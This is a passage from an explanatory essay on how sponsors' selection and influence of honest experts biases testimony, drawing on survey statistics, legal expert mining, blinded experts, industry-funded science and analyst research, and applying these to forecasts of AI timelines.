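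Response rates make the loss easier to understand. Marginal Revolution's *Big Data+Small Bias << Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020) explains that potential Trump voters' probability of answering need only be 0.001 lower than other voters'. That difference matters because only 1% of voters answer at all. If half the population supports Trump, about 0.95% of his supporters respond, compared with 1.05% of everyone else, and the poll puts him at 47.5% instead of 50%. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million answers is less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the pollster would be almost certain of a figure that is 2.5 points out. Meng warns that more data makes this kind of false confidence stronger.

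In the model of people joining AI, the selection is far stronger than in any election poll. With f at 0.1, an error of −14 years and a σ of 8 years, ρ is about −0.58 and m about 0.3. A listener who took the joiners' average at face value would be 14 years out, whether a hundred people joined or a hundred thousand. They would do better to ask one person picked at random from everyone who had looked at the question, who would typically be 8 years out. This relies on the model's assumption that the population is right on average, since Meng's formula measures the distance to the population's opinion and not to the truth.

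Nobody can estimate ρ from the answers alone, because the sample includes only people who responded. Meng could estimate it because the election revealed the true figure, and he proposes using such estimates as a starting point for the next election. A survey about AI in the 2030s has no result to check against yet, so any value of ρ for it has to come from another source.

### Can a follower's opinion count?

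The formula for the effective number of opinions implies that a colleague whose error always matches another's adds nothing. Philosophers have argued over whether this is true of people who simply defer to someone else. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from his followers' opinions, even though each follower is as reliable as the guru.

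Goldman's argument uses likelihood ratios. When a leader and a follower both assert a claim, their combined ratio is the leader's own ratio multiplied by this fraction:

chance that the follower agrees with the leader if the claim is true / chance that the follower agrees with the leader if the claim is false

A follower who would agree regardless is as likely to agree when the leader is wrong as when he is right. The ratio of those two chances is 1, so her agreement doesn't change the listener's odds after hearing the leader. The same is true of someone who agrees with the leader only 40% of the time, if it is 40% whether he is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". To add evidence, a follower must be more likely to agree when the leader is right, perhaps because she looks for objections to his reasons before accepting them.

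The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, people may treat experts' opinions as independent and count how many experts hold each view. Goldman replied that experts in one field very often take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same person. The evidence from Google supports Goldman on this point, since even opinions on side issues spread between colleagues at nearby desks.

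Coady's *When experts disagree* (2006) rejects the principle that an expert's followers add no evidence for the expert's view. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, by Alves and Posselt, recounts Coady's example of a weather forecaster whom many sensible people trust because they know his record. These people may be bad at forecasting the weather but good at judging forecasters. If so, their trust is evidence that he is reliable, and therefore evidence for what he says.

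Jennifer Lackey defended dependent opinions in 2013 on related grounds. According to Barnett, Lackey distinguishes blind copying from dependence in which a person assesses the source's reliability, watches for contrary evidence and compares the claim with what she already believes. Suppose that a student in a logic exam copies his neighbour's answer but checks it first. His agreement is still some evidence that the answer is right, because he might have found a mistake.

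An invented example suggests that Goldman and his critics disagree less than they seem to. A listener thinks it equally likely that AI will or won't outdo people at most mental work within five years. A research director says it will. The listener thinks the director is equally likely to be a good forecaster, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right 50% of the time. The director's statement raises the listener's probability to 70%. The director's colleagues know nothing about the question itself, but they have some sense of who forecasts well. Each would follow a good forecaster 80% of the time and a poor one 40% of the time. When one of them agrees with the director, the listener's probability rises to 77%.

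This follower passes Goldman's test. He is more likely to agree with the director when she is right, because she is right more often if she is good. So Coady is correct that followers can add evidence, and Goldman's formula gives the amount. As more colleagues separately judge the director and follow her, the listener's confidence in the forecast approaches 90% but goes no higher. The listener becomes sure that the director is good, but even good forecasters are wrong one time in ten.

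Barnett's proposed test for these cases is whether the listener could have predicted the agreement from the leader's opinion alone. If she doesn't know how the colleagues judged the director, she learns this from their agreement. If she already knows that they trust the director and will repeat what the director says, hearing them do so adds nothing, since she has already taken their trust into account.

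Selection weakens Coady's defence of followers. In his example, people who distrusted the weather forecaster would still be around to say so. At a company, people who found the research director unconvincing may have left or never applied. If only those who trust her remain, the listener could have predicted their agreement just from knowing that they work there. In a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, Alexandra (2014) finds his argument persuasive for climate scientists, who have the training to judge one another's work. But when discussing rumours, Alexandra objects that members of a group may find a false claim plausible because it fits other false beliefs they share. The same could happen when a company's staff judge their own director.

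### Scatter and direction

A listener can use the effective number of opinions to estimate how far a group's average is likely to stray, but not in which direction. Google's traders leaned towards outcomes that were good for the company, but neighbours could have traded just as similarly while leaning the other way. r could be the same for a group 14 years too early as for one 14 years too late.

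The measured correlation between experts' errors can be zero even in a badly biased group. If people who join AI are on average 14 years too early on every question, and their errors around that average are independent, a statistician who measures only the scatter will find no correlation. She will count a hundred of them as a hundred independent opinions, although their average will still be 14 years too early.

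Widening the range may not be enough to correct for such a bias. In the example where the true date is 2050 and the joiners' average is 2036, a listener who allows for a shared bias of about 4 years in either direction gets a range from roughly 2028 to 2044, which still misses the true date. If she widened it enough to include 2050, she would also have to take seriously dates in the early 2020s, which have already passed. She would have to move the centre of the range instead, which requires knowing the direction of the bias.

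## What happens when a sponsor chooses among honest experts?

When a sponsor picks the experts, a listener can usually guess the direction of the bias, because the sponsor gains from one answer. The size of the bias is harder to guess, even if every expert is honest. When nobody in a field would change an opinion for money, a sponsor can still decide which opinions people hear by choosing whom to hire, fund or put on a stage, as the lawyer did in Bernstein's example of the disputed Picasso.

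### Expert mining

Gelbach (2014), in *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure*, describes how a lawyer can hire several experts, ask each for a report on the same question, and call only the one with the most favourable report to testify. He names this "expert mining" after data mining, in which a researcher runs many tests and reports the one that worked. An American court can exclude an expert who reran a test until she liked the result. But the federal rules largely prevent the other side from questioning experts who don't testify, so a lawyer can get the same effect by spreading the tests over several experts.

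In a hypothetical example, each expert supports a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. Support from one expert picked at random therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4. A litigant instead consults five experts and shows the jury one favourable opinion. If the claim is true, the litigant almost certainly finds a supporter. If it is false, all five experts reject it 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so the litigant finds a supporter the other 67% of the time, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5.

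| Experts consulted | Chance of finding a supporter if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability for a jury that starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 2.7 | 40% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 67% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 89% | 1.1 | 22% |

The jury sees one honest expert in every row. If it assumes the first row applies when the litigant consulted five experts, it will end up at 50% instead of 27%.

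Mining works only if experts disagree. If all five would make the same mistakes, consulting five is the same as consulting one, and the ratio stays at 4. When experts' errors are correlated, a hundred colleagues are worth only a few independent opinions, and a sponsor has less to choose from.

In his own example, Gelbach assumes that a soil test wrongly finds contamination in clean soil 5% of the time and misses real contamination 25% of the time. A defendant with contaminated soil who runs ten tests has a 94% chance of at least one clean result. A plaintiff suing over clean soil needs fifteen tests to have a 54% chance of at least one that finds contamination. Mining is therefore cheaper for the side that benefits from the more common kind of error, and Gelbach expects that side will often be the defendant.

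### Disclosing the number of experts

The American judge Richard Posner suggested making lawyers name every expert they approached before settling on one. Suppose a litigant in the 80/20 example hires experts one at a time and stops at the first supporter. A jury that knows how many experts were hired can then infer that all but the last opposed the litigant. If the first expert is a supporter, the ratio is 4. If the first supporter is the second expert, the two opinions cancel out and the ratio is 1. If it is the fifth, the ratio is 1/64, which is strong evidence against the litigant.

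Gelbach argues that disclosure would reduce mining but not end it. Suppose a soil test gives a false alarm 5% of the time and misses contamination 20% of the time. If one test finds contamination and another doesn't, the negative result is more likely to be wrong, and a jury that started at 50% should raise its estimate of the chance of contamination to 77%. A plaintiff whose first expert found no contamination could therefore gain by hiring a second and disclosing both. Courts could stop this by admitting only the first expert, but Gelbach isn't sure they should, because extra opinions help a jury that knows how many there were.

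The same applies to forecasts of a date. Suppose, as in the earlier model, that AI will outdo people at most mental work in 2050, and that forecasters are right on average with a standard deviation of 8 years. A sponsor asks five at random and publishes the earliest date, which will on average be 2041. A listener who knows that it was the earliest of five can add nine years. She will then typically be off by 5.4 years, compared with 8 years if she had heard from one forecaster picked at random, because she also knows that the other four gave later dates. But if she doesn't know whether the sponsor asked one person or twenty, the right correction could be anywhere from zero to 15 years.

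### Lawyers know whom to call

All this assumes that the lawyer draws experts at random and learns their views afterwards. Robertson, replying to Gelbach in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, says that competent lawyers often don't choose this way, because they know experts' track records from earlier cases, published verdicts, professional affiliations and advertisements in magazines for plaintiffs' lawyers. He cites Kesselheim and Studdert's finding that only 21% of the doctors who often testified about brain injuries at birth came close to dividing their work evenly between plaintiffs and defendants.

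Drawing experts at random is also expensive, since each new expert charges hundreds of dollars an hour and needs several hours to learn the case. So the lawyer picks the one most likely to help. That may be someone who already has strong views or someone easy to lead, and only the first case is pure selection.

An invented field of ten experts shows why disclosure then fails. Six always reach the right answer, two always say yes and two always say no, and all ten believe what they say. An expert picked at random from this field supports a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, as before. But a lawyer who knows their records can call one of the two who always say yes and truthfully tell the jury that she consulted only one expert. The jury will give the testimony a ratio of 4, though its real ratio is 1.

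A sponsor can do this with AI timelines too. If it has read the published forecasts of a hundred people from the population above, it can invite the one with the earliest date, which will on average be 20 years too early, and report that it asked one person. Gelbach noted that parties could sort experts by their public views, but thought cross-examination could expose such experts to attack for having made up their minds in advance. That helps in a courtroom, but conference guests aren't cross-examined in the same way.

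Retained experts can differ widely. *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (Robertson and Yokum, 2012) describes a study in which Gitlin and colleagues compared radiologists in asbestos cases. Those working for plaintiffs' lawyers reported abnormalities 95.9% of the time, compared with 4.5% for a second panel. The second panel wasn't neutral either, because Gitlin's team did the research on behalf of defence lawyers.

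A "yes" from someone who says yes 95.9% of the time is weak evidence. At most, it multiplies the chance of an abnormality by 1/0.959, so a chance of 50% could rise only to 52%. These figures don't show whether lawyers found radiologists who already read images that way or whether the work changed how they read them. Distinguishing the two requires randomly assigning experts to sides, which researchers have done in experiments with forensic experts.

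### Blinded experts

In *Blind Expertise*, Robertson (2010) proposed a procedure that deals with both selection and influence. A lawyer tells an intermediary what kind of expert the case needs and hands over the file. The intermediary chooses a qualified person, for example at random from a screened list, so the lawyer can't select by opinion. The intermediary then passes on the file without revealing which side is asking, so the expert can't lean towards whoever is paying. The expert writes a report, and the lawyer decides whether to use it.

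If the report is unfavourable, the lawyer can drop it and either hire an ordinary expert or settle the case, and the other side generally won't find out. To keep lawyers from consulting blinded experts until one agrees with them, Robertson would require anyone who uses a blinded opinion at trial to disclose every other blinded opinion they obtained on that question. The stricter version in the Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts* allows no second try. With the 80/20 figures, a litigant who gets one try will have a favourable report 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, so the ratio stays at 4 even though unfavourable reports remain hidden.

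Gelbach and Robertson disagree about whether a lawyer would ever want a second blinded expert. Gelbach argues that two conflicting opinions can still help one side, but this requires a jury that knows how often experts err in each direction. Robertson replies that no such error rates exist for most testimony, such as a doctor's opinion on whether a colleague's care was good enough. He also thinks a lawyer with one unfavorable blinded report would do better to go back to an ordinary expert than to show the jury two conflicting opinions. Robertson's objection about error rates seems right for AI timelines, since nobody can test a forecaster on hundreds of known cases of AI overtaking people.

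Robertson and Yokum tested whether jurors would believe blinded experts. They showed 275 mock jurors an online video of a staged medical malpractice trial with two medical experts, randomly varying whether one of them or neither was blinded. The doctor in the story had been negligent, but only 46% of jurors said so when neither expert was blinded. A blinded expert for either side doubled that side's odds of winning and moved the damages by more than $100,000 in its favour. At those odds, a blinded expert for the plaintiff would raise the chance of a negligence finding from 46% to 63%, and one for the defence would lower it to 30%.

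*Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016), a chapter on follow-up studies, reports mixed results. Juries deliberating on a civil case also found blinded experts more credible, though the facts of the case and the jurors' cultural values still mattered a great deal. In a criminal trial, a blinded expert testifying for the defence made acquittal more likely, but one testifying for the prosecution did not similarly help its case. Perhaps jurors already assumed that the prosecution's experts were neutral.

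These experiments measured how much jurors trusted blinded experts, not how often those experts were right. Even a random draw of experts shows only what people in the field think. If a sponsor has already shaped the field, the intermediary will draw from a list of experts who tend to favor the sponsor's position.

### The heart drugs

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe how a sponsor can do that without changing anyone's mind. Their historical case is drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Because irregular heartbeats come before most heart attacks, some cardiologists thought suppressing them would save lives. The Harvard professor Bernard Lown, who proposed the idea, warned in 1979 that the drugs could make the problem worse and that most patients needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged drugs by whether patients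 died.

Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic. They judged the drugs by whether heartbeats became regular. A researcher can find that out in days or weeks, while a study of survival takes years and costs far more. Drug companies looking for academic partners went to researchers like them. When the companies held a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Sceptics attended but did not get to present.

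Over the next few years, the funded researchers published many papers, wrote textbooks and joined government advisory panels. Their measure of success became standard, even among cardiologists with no industry money. Then a large randomised trial reported in 1989 that the drugs did not prevent heart attacks and greatly increased patients' risk of dying. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs caused tens of thousands of deaths, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

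Morganroth recommended much the same methods in 1986 as he had in 1978, before he worked with industry. This suggests that industry selected him rather than influenced him. Many industry-funded researchers also had leading roles in the trial that exposed the danger, which people protecting a sponsor would be unlikely to do.

Influence may have played some part, though. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Colleagues who heard about this had a reason to be careful about what they looked for. Holman and Bruner accept that conflicts of interest existed but argue that these weren't the main cause.

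### A community misled with nobody corrupted

Because the money might have influenced researchers unconsciously, Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which it can't. They adapted a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which scientists learn from their own experiments and those of their contacts.

Twenty scientists compare giving a drug, which works 45% of the time, with giving no drug, which works 50% of the time. Each scientist measures success slightly differently, so the rates they see differ from the true ones by a random amount. A scientist whose method overstates the drug's success might see it succeed 52% of the time. In each round, everyone runs trials of whichever option they think is better, then updates their beliefs using the new results. At the start, each scientist runs between 50 and 100 trials a round.

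Occasionally a scientist leaves, and a newcomer arrives and copies the method of someone already there. The scientists who run the most trials are the most likely to be copied. This represents how productive researchers train more students.

The company then funds every scientist whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points. The money pays for extra trials, 20 or 100 per round in the reported versions. It doesn't change what a scientist measures, believes or says.

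A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how this builds up. Suppose five of the twenty scientists use methods that favor the drug, and each scientist runs 75 trials a round. The five produce a quarter of the results and train a quarter of the newcomers. If the company pays for another 100 trials from each of the five, both shares rise to about 44%. Some of those newcomers then qualify for funding too. By the time half the scientists use such methods, that half trains 70% of the newcomers.

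In the simulations, even modest funding made the scientists noticeably less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding reduced the likelihood further. The company could do this only when the scientists measured success in different ways, because otherwise it had no reason to prefer one over another. Similarly, a lawyer gains nothing by consulting five experts who would all say the same thing.

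When methods differed a lot, the community was also led astray without any company, because a flattering method could spread by luck. So in the model, the company's funding made things worse, but the field would not necessarily have been right without it.

Adding a public funder could make things worse again. If it supports everyone who runs more than 75 trials a round, a scientist who runs 60 of her own and 20 for the company will qualify, while a colleague who runs 60 of her own and none for the company will not. The public money then goes disproportionately to the scientists whom the company already favours. When Holman and Bruner had the public funder ignore company-funded trials, the community did much better.

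### A funder that has to learn

The company in this model knows in advance which methods will make its drug look good. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) thought this was unrealistic and might explain the whole result. In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, they modeled a company that learns this by trial and error instead, using reinforcement learning.

Their model has 100 scientists, each with a fixed method. The methods give the correct answer 55% of the time on average, but some are more reliable than others. The company starts out knowing nothing about the scientists. It funds some, sees what they find, and becomes more likely to fund those whose results it liked. It learns nothing about scientists it doesn't fund, so half the time it chooses at random to keep exploring. After each of 400 rounds, all the scientists update their beliefs according to how many funded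 results pointed each way.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto expected the company to do worse without advance knowledge, but the company still disrupted the consensus. When methods varied widely, it could lead scientists to accept the false answer.

The more the scientists' methods vary in how often they find the correct answer, the more the company can distort the evidence by choosing whom to fund. Suppose it has learned enough to fund only the half of the scientists whose methods suit it best. If the methods' success rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, that half will still find the correct answer 53% of the time, and everyone who counts the results will move towards it. With a standard deviation of 10 points, they will find it only 47% of the time, and everyone who counts the results will move towards the false answer.

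The 2023 paper also tested a funder that picks scientists at random. On its own, this funder led scientists to the correct answer. When both it and the company funded scientists, methods had to vary more before the company could win. In the example with a standard deviation of 10 points, adding as many randomly funded results as company-funded ones brings the share of correct results back up to 51%, but with a standard deviation of 15 points, it reaches only 49%.

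Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto recommend exploring lotteries for research money, usually among proposals that have passed a quality check, but they did not compare a lottery with funding by merit in their model. They also doubt that a real public funder could follow Holman and Bruner's proposal to ignore industry-funded work, because scientists' disclosures are too unreliable.

Both models leave out real scientists' ability to question whether a method measures the right thing. Lown's group did this with the heart drugs, and a trial that counted deaths eventually settled the matter. The models show that honest people can go wrong in this way, but they can't show how often it happens.

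### Who gets heard

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from the technology industry. It checked 295 articles on social media in leading scientific journals for authors' ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. About half had ties recent enough for the journal's rules to require disclosure, but a reader could identify a tie from the article itself in only 20% of cases. So a reader would often not have known to ask who had chosen these experts.

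The companies' support was also concentrated. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years in which each company had funded or worked with each of the 1,210 authors, and found that a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the total. Articles with industry ties received about twice as much attention as the others, including citations, news coverage and mentions in policy documents. Authors with six or more of these articles almost always had an industry tie.

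Holman and Bruner's model predicts this pattern, but other explanations fit it too. Companies may seek out researchers who are already prominent, or company data may make for more interesting papers. Ties were especially common in research on how people share misinformation, and rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. A sponsor may therefore not need to favour any particular answer, because it can fund honest answers to the questions it finds convenient.

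Companies can also choose among their own staff. Scientists at technology companies generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish, as Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). This lets companies share results selectively, which *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) treats, together with the selective funding of scientists, as one of the subtler ways to bias a scientific community.

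Expert mining describes an AI company's workforce as a whole poorly, because the company hires most of its engineers for what they can build. It better describes the few people the company sends to testify or puts on a stage, and the outsiders it pays to write about timelines. Their forecasts have been selected twice, first by whatever drew people to the field and then by the company.

### Why sincerity is a weak defence

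Scientists who work for industry often resent being treated with suspicion. Holman and Bruner quote three who call it "completely irrational" because researchers in industry and academia come from the same universities and often the same laboratories. This is a reasonable reply to a charge of corruption, but a sponsor could still have chosen them for their views, even if all the candidates had identical training and perfect integrity.

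A listener who knows that an expert is sincere can rule out lying, but she still doesn't know why the sponsor chose that expert over another. A sponsor may even prefer sincere experts, since they don't contradict their earlier work and are harder to embarrass under questioning. Morganroth's papers from the 1970s are good evidence that he didn't change his views for money, but on Holman and Bruner's account, the companies wanted him because he already held those views.

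A listener learns more by asking who chose the expert, how many others that person considered, and what that person already knew about each one's opinions. If the answers suggest that the expert was chosen for a favorable opinion, the listener should give the testimony little weight, but should not treat it as evidence against the claim.

An expert whom the sponsor picked for his enthusiasm is most informative when he changes his mind, just as the AI employee is when disagreeing with the group. Winkle's warning about side effects was better evidence than another favourable report from Morganroth would have been, because the companies had chosen both men expecting good news.

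## How can selection and influence be told apart, and how large is each?

Few experts leave a record like Morganroth's from before anyone paid them, and a group's average opinion looks the same whether its members formed their views before or after taking the job. Researchers have therefore tried to separate selection from influence in other ways, such as assigning experts to sides at random, tracking who enters and leaves a field, comparing two statements by the same person, and letting employees bet on their own company.

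### Experts assigned to a side by chance

Some American states can confine sex offenders after their prison sentences end, and the hearings often come down to one side's psychologist against the other's. In an early study of these hearings, the psychopathy scores that opposing experts gave the same offenders had an intraclass correlation of only 0.39, according to Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training for field reliability challenges*. Roughly speaking, 39% of the variation in scores came from differences between offenders, and the rest came from the experts. The differences between opposing experts' scores also favored the side that had hired each expert.

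Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, explain why such field studies can't tell selection from influence. A prosecutor may have picked a psychologist who gives everyone high scores, or the psychologist may have given higher scores because a prosecutor was paying.

To separate selection from influence, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offender files, and reported the results in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They randomly assigned the experts to be told that they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. The experts, who thought the job was real, had taken a two-day course on two standard scoring instruments. A few weeks later they came back to meet a lawyer, who was in on the deception.

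He talked to each group for about 15 minutes, as Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes. He told the "defence" experts that not every sex offender is likely to reoffend, and the "prosecution" experts that the offenders his office took to trial were more dangerous than most. He also hinted at more paid work. The researchers threw out the data from four people who suspected something was wrong.

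Because the experts were assigned to sides at random, the two groups should have had the same views, on average, before they met the lawyer. The researchers also compared the groups' attitudes toward the confinement laws and found no difference. Selection therefore can't explain a gap between their scores, and neither can better information on one side, since everyone read the same files.

Prosecution experts gave higher scores than defence experts, with a gap of d = 0.85 at its largest, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.85 times the standard deviation within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

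The gap was wider on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, the instrument that leaves more to judgement. It gives a score out of 40 based on traits such as superficial charm. On the three main cases, prosecution experts scored offenders about three points higher than defence experts did. In ordinary research, two people who score the same person come within two points of each other 92% of the time. Murrie's team paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if they were meeting in court. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher. Normal error would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3%.

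The other instrument, the Static-99R, depends less on subjective judgement. The prosecution's score was higher by more than two standard errors in 18–20% of pairs. But the difference between the groups' averages was statistically significant in only one of four cases, according to a forensic psychologist's summary, *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013).

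A separate experiment also suggests that experts favour their side more when the evidence leaves room for judgement. In the study described in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, researchers varied how suggestively police had questioned a child witness. They concluded that allegiance may be more likely when the evidence is not blatantly flawed. Forecasting when AI will outdo people at most mental work takes far more judgement than scoring a psychopathy checklist, so there is little reason to expect AI forecasters to be less susceptible to allegiance.

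### What the random experiment leaves open

Even with a d of 0.85, the side an expert worked for would explain only about 15% of the variance in scores. Most of the rest comes from differences between individual experts. For one offender, scores ranged from about 12 to 35 among prosecution experts and from about 17 to 34 among defence experts. Someone who corrected perfectly for the hiring side would still be very unsure of the right score.

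The researchers also couldn't identify which experts were susceptible. Experience didn't predict it, and a few extreme cases didn't account for the result. The experts' own opinions didn't help either, as those in public institutions thought private practitioners were the vulnerable ones, and older experts suspected younger ones.

The experiment also had no group of experts who worked for neither side, so it measured only the gap between the two sides. If the lawyer influenced both groups equally, he moved each by about a point and a half, but he might have moved only one of them. This matters for AI companies because the natural comparison for their staff is a forecaster with no sponsor, not one whose sponsor wants the opposite answer.

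Some of the effect might not be influence. When the lawyer said that his office prosecuted especially dangerous people, an honest expert could have treated that as information about the files. This probably explains little of the effect, since a psychopathy score is supposed to describe one person's traits, whatever the other defendants are like.

On the other hand, real lawyers have weeks or months to win an expert over, so Murrie's team thinks their influence is stronger in real cases than in the experiment. If so, subtracting the gap in the experiment from the gap in real trials would not isolate selection, because the remainder would also include real lawyers' extra influence.

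### Psychologists who choose their side

Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, looked for selection in the same profession. She measured 206 forensic psychologists' support for the death penalty on a scale from 1 to 9 and asked whose requests they would accept in a death penalty case.

Of the psychologists, 68% would work for any of the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 20% would work for none of them. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would work for the prosecution but not the defence. The 18 who refused only the prosecution had an average score of 2.04, about 1.1 standard deviations below the 3.33 average of those who would work for anyone. The psychologists who chose a side were therefore quite different from those who didn't.

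But there were too few of them to matter much. If lawyers on each side hired at random from everyone willing to work for them, the prosecution's experts would average 3.33 and the defence's 3.18, a gap of only 0.12 standard deviations.

This measures attitudes, and a gap in attitudes need not produce an equal gap in professional opinions. Neal also asked people what they would do rather than observing what they did. Real lawyers don't hire at random, so the 0.12 is an estimate of the effect of experts' self-selection, before any lawyer chooses among them.

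Neal found another kind of selection that comparing the two sides would not reveal. Psychologists who would take no death penalty work scored 2.69, while those who would take some scored 3.19. Opponents of the death penalty are therefore less common among the experts on both sides. Likewise, comparing staff at AI companies with AI researchers at universities would not show a leaning that led both groups into AI.

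### Analysts who stop covering a company

Stock analysts work for banks and brokers, and publish earnings forecasts and advice on which shares to buy. Their advice is too favourable on average. In *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, McNichols and O'Brien (1997) asked whether analysts' choice of which companies to cover could partly explain this. They studied 523 analysts at 129 brokerage firms, covering 3,774 companies.

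*The Trouble with Good News* (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 1997) summarises findings that analysts start covering a company when they have good news about it and stop when the news turns bad. An analyst who has just soured on a company often publishes nothing further, so her last report is still favourable.

Selection alone can raise an average forecast substantially. In an invented example, ten analysts honestly expect a company to earn $1, $2, $3 and so on up to $10 a share, an average of $5.50. If the three most pessimistic analysts stop covering the company, the published average rises to $7, even though the other seven haven't changed their forecasts.

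McNichols and O'Brien also found that companies that analysts had just started covering earned a higher return on equity than those they already covered. Companies they dropped earned less, and companies that no analyst in the sample covered earned less still. The analysts' enthusiasm was therefore partly justified, and an investor who ignored it because of the selection would have lost useful information.

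This design is weak because it shows which analysts stopped covering a company but not why. McNichols suggests several motives, including that almost any client might buy a share but only its current owners can easily sell it, and that a company's managers are both a source of information and possible customers for the analyst's bank. An analyst who drops a company to avoid offending its managers has written nothing she disbelieves, but her incentives still determined what investors could read. From outside, this kind of influence looks just like selection.

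Analysts were also slower with bad news when they did publish it. The median time was 98 days between upgrades and 127 days between downgrades. The same pattern could appear at an AI company without anyone leaving, if staff whose timelines have lengthened post about them less often.

### Two statements by one analyst

Analysts at a bank that helped a company sell its shares give that company better recommendations than other analysts do. The bank's fees may have influenced them, or the bank may have taken the company on because its analyst already liked it.

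*Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007, revised 2014) tests for selection and influence by comparing analysts' recommendations to buy or sell with their forecasts of the year's earnings. An analyst who sincerely thinks too highly of a company should be too positive in both, while one who is positive for strategic reasons has a motive to inflate only the recommendation.

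Analysts have more reason to inflate recommendations than earnings forecasts because small and large investors respond to them differently. Malmendier and Shanthikumar used records of trades on the New York Stock Exchange to show that small investors take recommendations at face value, while large investors allow for the bias. An inflated recommendation therefore attracts small buyers and does little harm to the analyst's reputation. Inflating an earnings forecast would do more harm, because large investors pay attention to its size. Company managers also prefer a modest forecast because their company can then beat it.

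The averages fit this account. Analysts whose bank had recently underwritten a company's shares said "buy" or "strong buy" 63% of the time, compared with 54% for other analysts, but their earnings forecasts were, if anything, slightly lower. They also left a "strong buy" in place about 40 days longer than other analysts, but updated their earnings forecasts just as quickly.

Averages could mislead if different kinds of analyst covered different companies, so the main test compared the recommendation and the forecast that an analyst issued for the same company on the same day. It included only analysts who were affiliated with some companies and not with others, and it measured both statements against the consensus of other analysts. When analysts had no affiliation with the company, a recommendation more positive than the consensus tended to come with a slightly more positive forecast, but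 the link was not statistically significant. The link reversed for companies they were affiliated with, where a rise of one standard deviation in the optimism of the recommendation went with a forecast that was 59% more pessimistic.

Sincere optimism does not easily explain that reversal. These analysts' long-term growth forecasts were also lower than those of other analysts, which makes it less likely that they expected a poor year followed by rapid growth. The statistical evidence is only moderately strong, since such a result would occur by chance 3.6% to 4.6% of the time in the main versions of the test.

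### Do more than half of analysts distort?

Malmendier and Shanthikumar also looked for strategic distortion among analysts in general. They subtracted the optimism of the forecast, suitably scaled, from the optimism of the recommendation, and counted any positive result as strategic distortion. By this measure, they found distortion among "more than half of all analysts".

In 56% of the pairs, the recommendation was the more optimistic of the two statements. That is only slightly more than noise alone would produce, because two honest but noisy statements will also differ, and the recommendation will be the more optimistic one about half the time. The median difference was close to zero.

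Repetition is better evidence that some analysts distort advice on purpose. An analyst who had distorted advice on a company had a 62% probability of doing so the next time, compared with 49% for an analyst who had not. If the apparent distortions were pure noise, these two figures would be the same.

A rough calculation suggests how many strategic analysts it would take to produce this pattern. Suppose 12% of analysts always shade their recommendation, and for the other 88% the result is a coin toss. Then 56% of all pairs would be positive. A positive pair would be followed by another 61% of the time, and any other pair would be followed by a positive one 50% of the time. These figures almost exactly match the real ones. Other mixtures could fit as well, but far fewer than half of all analysts need to be strategic to explain the data.

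The gap in persistence grows to 75% against 34% when the count includes old recommendations still in force. Malmendier and Shanthikumar see this as a sign that analysts distort by delaying downgrades. Some of the increase may be automatic, though, because the same old recommendation can count several times.

Analysts who had distorted advice on one company were only slightly more likely than other analysts to distort it on another (55% compared with 51%). So distortion seems to depend more on an analyst's relationship with a particular company than on the analyst's character.

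The test has two gaps when used to separate selection from influence. First, it measures optimism against the consensus, so it can't detect a bias that all analysts share. Second, it can detect influence only in analysts whose recommendations and forecasts disagree, so it catches only the conscious one of Bernstein's three sources of bias. If an analyst's bonus has led her to believe that a company is wonderful, she will issue a glowing recommendation and a high forecast, and the test will classify her as a sincere optimist.

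### Employees who bet on their own company

Google's internal prediction markets, which showed that neighbours trade alike, also show how far off employees' forecasts were. Many of the markets were about the company's own goals, so researchers could tell which outcomes would be good news. Cowgill and colleagues found that in markets with two outcomes, the better one for Google traded at an average of 46% but came true about 20% of the time, counting each trade equally.

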